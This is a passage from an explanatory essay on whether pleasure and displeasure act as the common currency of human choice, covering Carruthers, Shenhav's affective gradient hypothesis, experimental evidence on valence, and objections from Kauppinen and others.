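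Carruthers thinks evolution is unlikely to have made people choose by the prospect of good and bad experiences, since only the effects of their choices matter for survival and reproduction. Barlassina answers that evolution modifies what already exists, and that humans tend to think about the future by simulating experiences. He also cites studies in which people's current hunger influenced the food they chose for a later time, which suggests that they use their current state to simulate a future one. Carruthers accepts that people imagine sights and tastes when they plan, but maintains that they then assess what they have imagined, such as the food, rather than the experience of imagining it.

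Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, argue in a different way that pleasantness and unpleasantness are commands. They hold that a mental state describes the world if it carries more information about the world than about behaviour, and is a command if it carries more about behaviour. If we learn that Anna sees a tree, we know something about her surroundings but little about what she will do. If we learn only that she finds something unpleasant, we can guess that she will try to get less of it, but we don't know whether it is, say, a burn, a smell or a tune.

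Carruthers could reply that unpleasantness does carry information about the world, namely that something is bad for Anna. Even if Martínez and Barlassina are right, hedonism doesn't follow, because they deliberately leave open whether the commands concern experiences or objects. Only commands about experiences would make Anna's own feelings her goal.

### Feelings without a common currency

In his *affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav makes the bolder claim that feelings are the only kind of value that drives action, whether the action is impulsive or carefully planned. He excludes habits and other behaviour that may not depend on value.

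Shenhav argues that at any moment people have several possible situations in mind, each with a feeling attached. Someone writing a grant application may be thinking about winning the grant, missing the deadline, eating lunch and reading a new email. Each available action makes some of these situations more likely and others less so. The *gradient* describes how the person's expected feelings would change with each action, and people act to improve those feelings. Situations that are vivid or seem likely have more influence.

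Suppose meeting the deadline would feel like +10 and missing it like −10, and another hour's work would raise the chance of meeting it from 50% to 70%. The expected feeling would then rise from 0 to (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 10) = 4. If lunch would improve the writer's feelings by 3, the writer should keep working, but as hunger grows, lunch will become the better choice. The changing feelings explain the switch, so there is no need for separate, competing goals of finishing the application and eating.

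This example adds the feelings on one scale, but Shenhav thinks the brain may not do so. Each feeling could directly strengthen or weaken particular actions, at the same time as the others. His hedonic account therefore doesn't need a common currency, which helps him avoid Walasek and Brown's objections to a universal scale. Sripada, by contrast, defends a common currency but doesn't require it to involve feelings. On Shenhav's account, the brain must still resolve the conflict between hunger and the deadline, and he leaves open how it does this.

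Few people feel strongly about most of what they do in a day. Shenhav therefore counts slight, brief and almost neutral feelings, and allows a person to have several at once. This makes the hypothesis more plausible for dull decisions, but it also makes it easier to find some feeling behind any action. It needs predictions that could fail, and Shenhav makes several:

- People's feelings about outcomes should predict their choices better than the objective size of the rewards.
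- Expected feelings should influence whether people make a decision at all, and how much effort they put into it.
- Whether someone resists a temptation should depend on the strength and vividness of the feelings on each side, not on how strongly they identify with an ideal or future self.
- If people can't compare feelings directly, their regret should depend on the values of the individual options as well as the difference between them.

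Other theories that give feelings a role share the first prediction, but the last is more distinctive. Suppose Anna picks an evening worth 4 over one worth 6, and on another day picks one worth 14 over one worth 16. If regret depended only on how much she lost by her choice, it would be the same both times, but under Shenhav's hypothesis it could differ.

### Evidence that pleasantness guides choice

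*Positive Valence Functions as a Common Currency for Affective Decision-Making* tests whether people compare different pleasures on one scale. In two studies, with 220 and 388 university students, researchers used short video clips to produce different positive emotions and examined how students chose between them. If students used one scale, emotions such as amusement and awe would be equally attractive when they were equally pleasant, but if they used a separate scale for each emotion, a student might still prefer the amusement.

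The first study compared these explanations using *Brier Skill Scores*, which measure how much better a model predicts choices than a simpler forecast does. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to the clip that a student then chooses. Its squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. A 50% forecast would have an error of 0.25, so the model's skill relative to that forecast is 1 − (0.04 ÷ 0.25) = 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The model that treated pleasantness as the same across emotions explained the students' choices best. In the second study, pleasantness also explained choices better than preferences for particular emotions did.

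These results support the hedonist's claim that people can compare unlike pleasures. But the students were choosing between emotional experiences, and pleasantness is an obvious basis for that kind of choice. The results may not extend to Anna's choice, because she won't experience her friend's comfort herself. The studies also covered only positive emotions, so they can't show how people weigh pleasure against pain.

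They also don't show that pleasantness *caused* the choices. Shenhav describes the rival view that feelings are by-products of value. For example, happiness might reflect recent prediction errors, and regret the value of a missed option. Feelings could then predict choices without affecting them. To rule this out, researchers have to change a feeling without changing the options.

Paracetamol may offer a way to do this. Barlassina cites two studies of the drug. Nathan DeWall and colleagues (2010) found that it reduces social as well as physical pain, and Geoffrey Durso and colleagues (2015) found that it weakens people's reactions to both pleasant and unpleasant things. Carruthers takes such findings as evidence that different feelings share one kind of valence. But the drug might affect several systems at once, and reactions to pleasant and unpleasant things are not choices.

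Researchers could test choice using the formula that FitzGerald and colleagues applied to cash and mugs. If one option's valence exceeds another's by 2 units and *s* is 1, a person should choose it about 88% of the time. If paracetamol halved both valences, the gap would shrink to 1 and the figure would fall to about 73%. People would still usually choose the same option, but less consistently. Researchers would also have to check that the drug had not simply made people less attentive.

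Experiments on moods try to change a feeling that has nothing to do with the options. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were more satisfied on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. They seemed to have mistaken a mood caused by the weather for information about their lives. In 2013, however, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless analysed answers from more than a million Americans and found that the day's weather had almost no relation to life satisfaction, which casts doubt on the original result. Rating one's whole life also differs from choosing between two evenings.

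### Is valence one kind of thing?

Carruthers's account requires a single valence that can attach to music, friendship and effort alike. In *Levels of Valence*, Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) argued that people evaluate things as good or bad in at least five ways, by how pleasant they are, whether they help with a goal, whether they give the person power, whether they fit the person's sense of self, and whether they are morally right. These evaluations can conflict, as when browsing Facebook at work is pleasant but gets in the way of a goal. Shuman and colleagues suggested that people combine these "micro-valences" into one overall "macro-valence" when they choose. Under their proposal, people still compare options on a single scale, but sensory pleasure is only one contribution to it.

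Researchers also use "affect" for different things. In *Sensory versus Core Affect* (2018), Aydede notes that neuroscientists such as Berridge mostly study the pleasantness of sensations, while many psychologists study *core affect*, a general background feeling that need not be about anything. Some of these psychologists hold that a taste is pleasant only to the extent that it improves this background feeling. Aydede thinks instead that chocolate improves someone's mood because it already tastes pleasant. We may therefore learn little about core affect, on which Shenhav bases his hypothesis, from evidence about the pleasure of sugar.

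A 2026 conference abstract, *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, goes further and argues that valence and value are different. Much of the brain's processing of pleasantness depends on the sense involved. For example, most of the brain responses linked to the pleasantness of tastes differ from those linked to the pleasantness of sights. The activity that different pleasures share overlaps with activity that other researchers attribute to abstract value. According to the abstract, this shared activity is the common currency, and scientists have mistaken it for pleasure.

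Carruthers could reply that tastes and sights can differ in many ways and still be pleasant in the same way. The overlap between brain areas doesn't decide the question, because both sides expect it. But his acceptance of unconscious valence makes the objection harder to answer. If valence need not be felt, and we identify it by its role in choice, calling it pleasure adds little to a valuation account. To distinguish the two accounts, he needs evidence that the signal that drives choices also makes experiences pleasant when it is conscious. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) assesses studies of language models and warns that a common currency need not be valence. Williams argues that human brains probably represent value in several ways, and that a cool-headed chess player could track shifting values without feeling much pleasure or displeasure.

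### Reasons and earlier plans

Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, accepts that feelings can motivate people but denies that valence is the currency of deliberation. If Sandy lends someone a bicycle, gratitude may be enough to make them return the favour, but they might also do so without feeling grateful, just because they think it is right. Kauppinen thinks that beliefs about what is right or good, along with earlier plans and commitments, are central to how people deliberate. If deliberation has a common currency, he says, it is utility, which merely summarises how a person ranks the options, for whatever reasons.

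A hedonist would say that the thought of doing the right thing must have been pleasant, or the thought of not doing it unpleasant. Carruthers could make a more limited claim. He says scientists increasingly accept valence as the common currency of decisions, "at least" of intuitive ones, meaning those made without explicit reasoning in words. He also notes that progress towards a goal is pleasant and obstacles to it are unpleasant, so earlier plans can influence a choice through valence.

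Suppose Anna decided on Monday to visit her friend on Friday. When Friday comes, she finds the thought of the concert more pleasant, but she visits her friend anyway. Carruthers could say that abandoning her plan seemed unpleasant enough to outweigh the concert's appeal, but this would be circular without evidence of that displeasure besides her choice. He could also say that her existing goal overrode the valences, as the fourth step of his account allows. That may well be right, but then something other than pleasure and displeasure determined her choice.
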